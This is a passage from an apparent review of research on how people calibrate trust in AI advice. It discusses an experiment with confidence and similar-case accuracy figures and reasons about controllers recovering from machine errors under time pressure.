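| Answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

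Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also did slightly better than they would have by accepting every answer. As one would expect, the overall figure of 80% was of little use because it was the same for every case.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that accuracy on similar cases helps people calibrate their trust slightly better than confidence does. The data give little support for this, since the two groups did not differ significantly. Participants also saw only a number, such as "82.5%", without the tree's reasons, so they could not tell which features made a case risky. The experiment therefore tests case-by-case reliability figures, but it is a weak test of explanations that describe a weakness in words.

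The researchers chose the cases so that four of the AI's eight errors came with a low figure and four with a misleadingly high one. The most useful result is that, compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who saw either kind of figure followed its wrong answers less when the figure was low and more when it was high.

A statement of weakness thus helps people avoid the errors it covers but leaves them vulnerable to others. The decision tree was only 66% accurate at distinguishing the model's errors from its successes in a balanced set, where guessing would score 50%. For a control room, a short list of weaknesses that engineers have confirmed in tests may be safer than an automatic estimate for every recommendation. Operators would also need to know that the list is incomplete.

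### Recovering from an error when time is short

No published experiment appears to have varied the deadline after people saw a machine fail, so the effect of time pressure on recovery must largely be inferred. Gegoff's participants had 60 seconds and averaged less than 20 for a correct decision. The second experiment by Rieger and colleagues used a more demanding task, which is closer to time pressure but not equivalent to a shorter deadline.

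Time pressure could make operators keep whichever answer they already have. A hurried controller with no plan might then accept advice from a tool they distrust, while one with a plan might ignore even good advice. Their memory of the tool's last error may then influence them less than it would if they had time to think.

Knowing where the machine is weak should help when time is short, because recognising a situation is usually quicker than checking a recommendation. A controller with five seconds left can't recompute a turn but can see whether there is a storm nearby. But a controller who rejects the turn then needs an alternative. If plans made in the remaining seconds are wrong more than 40% of the time, following the doubtful advice is still the better choice.
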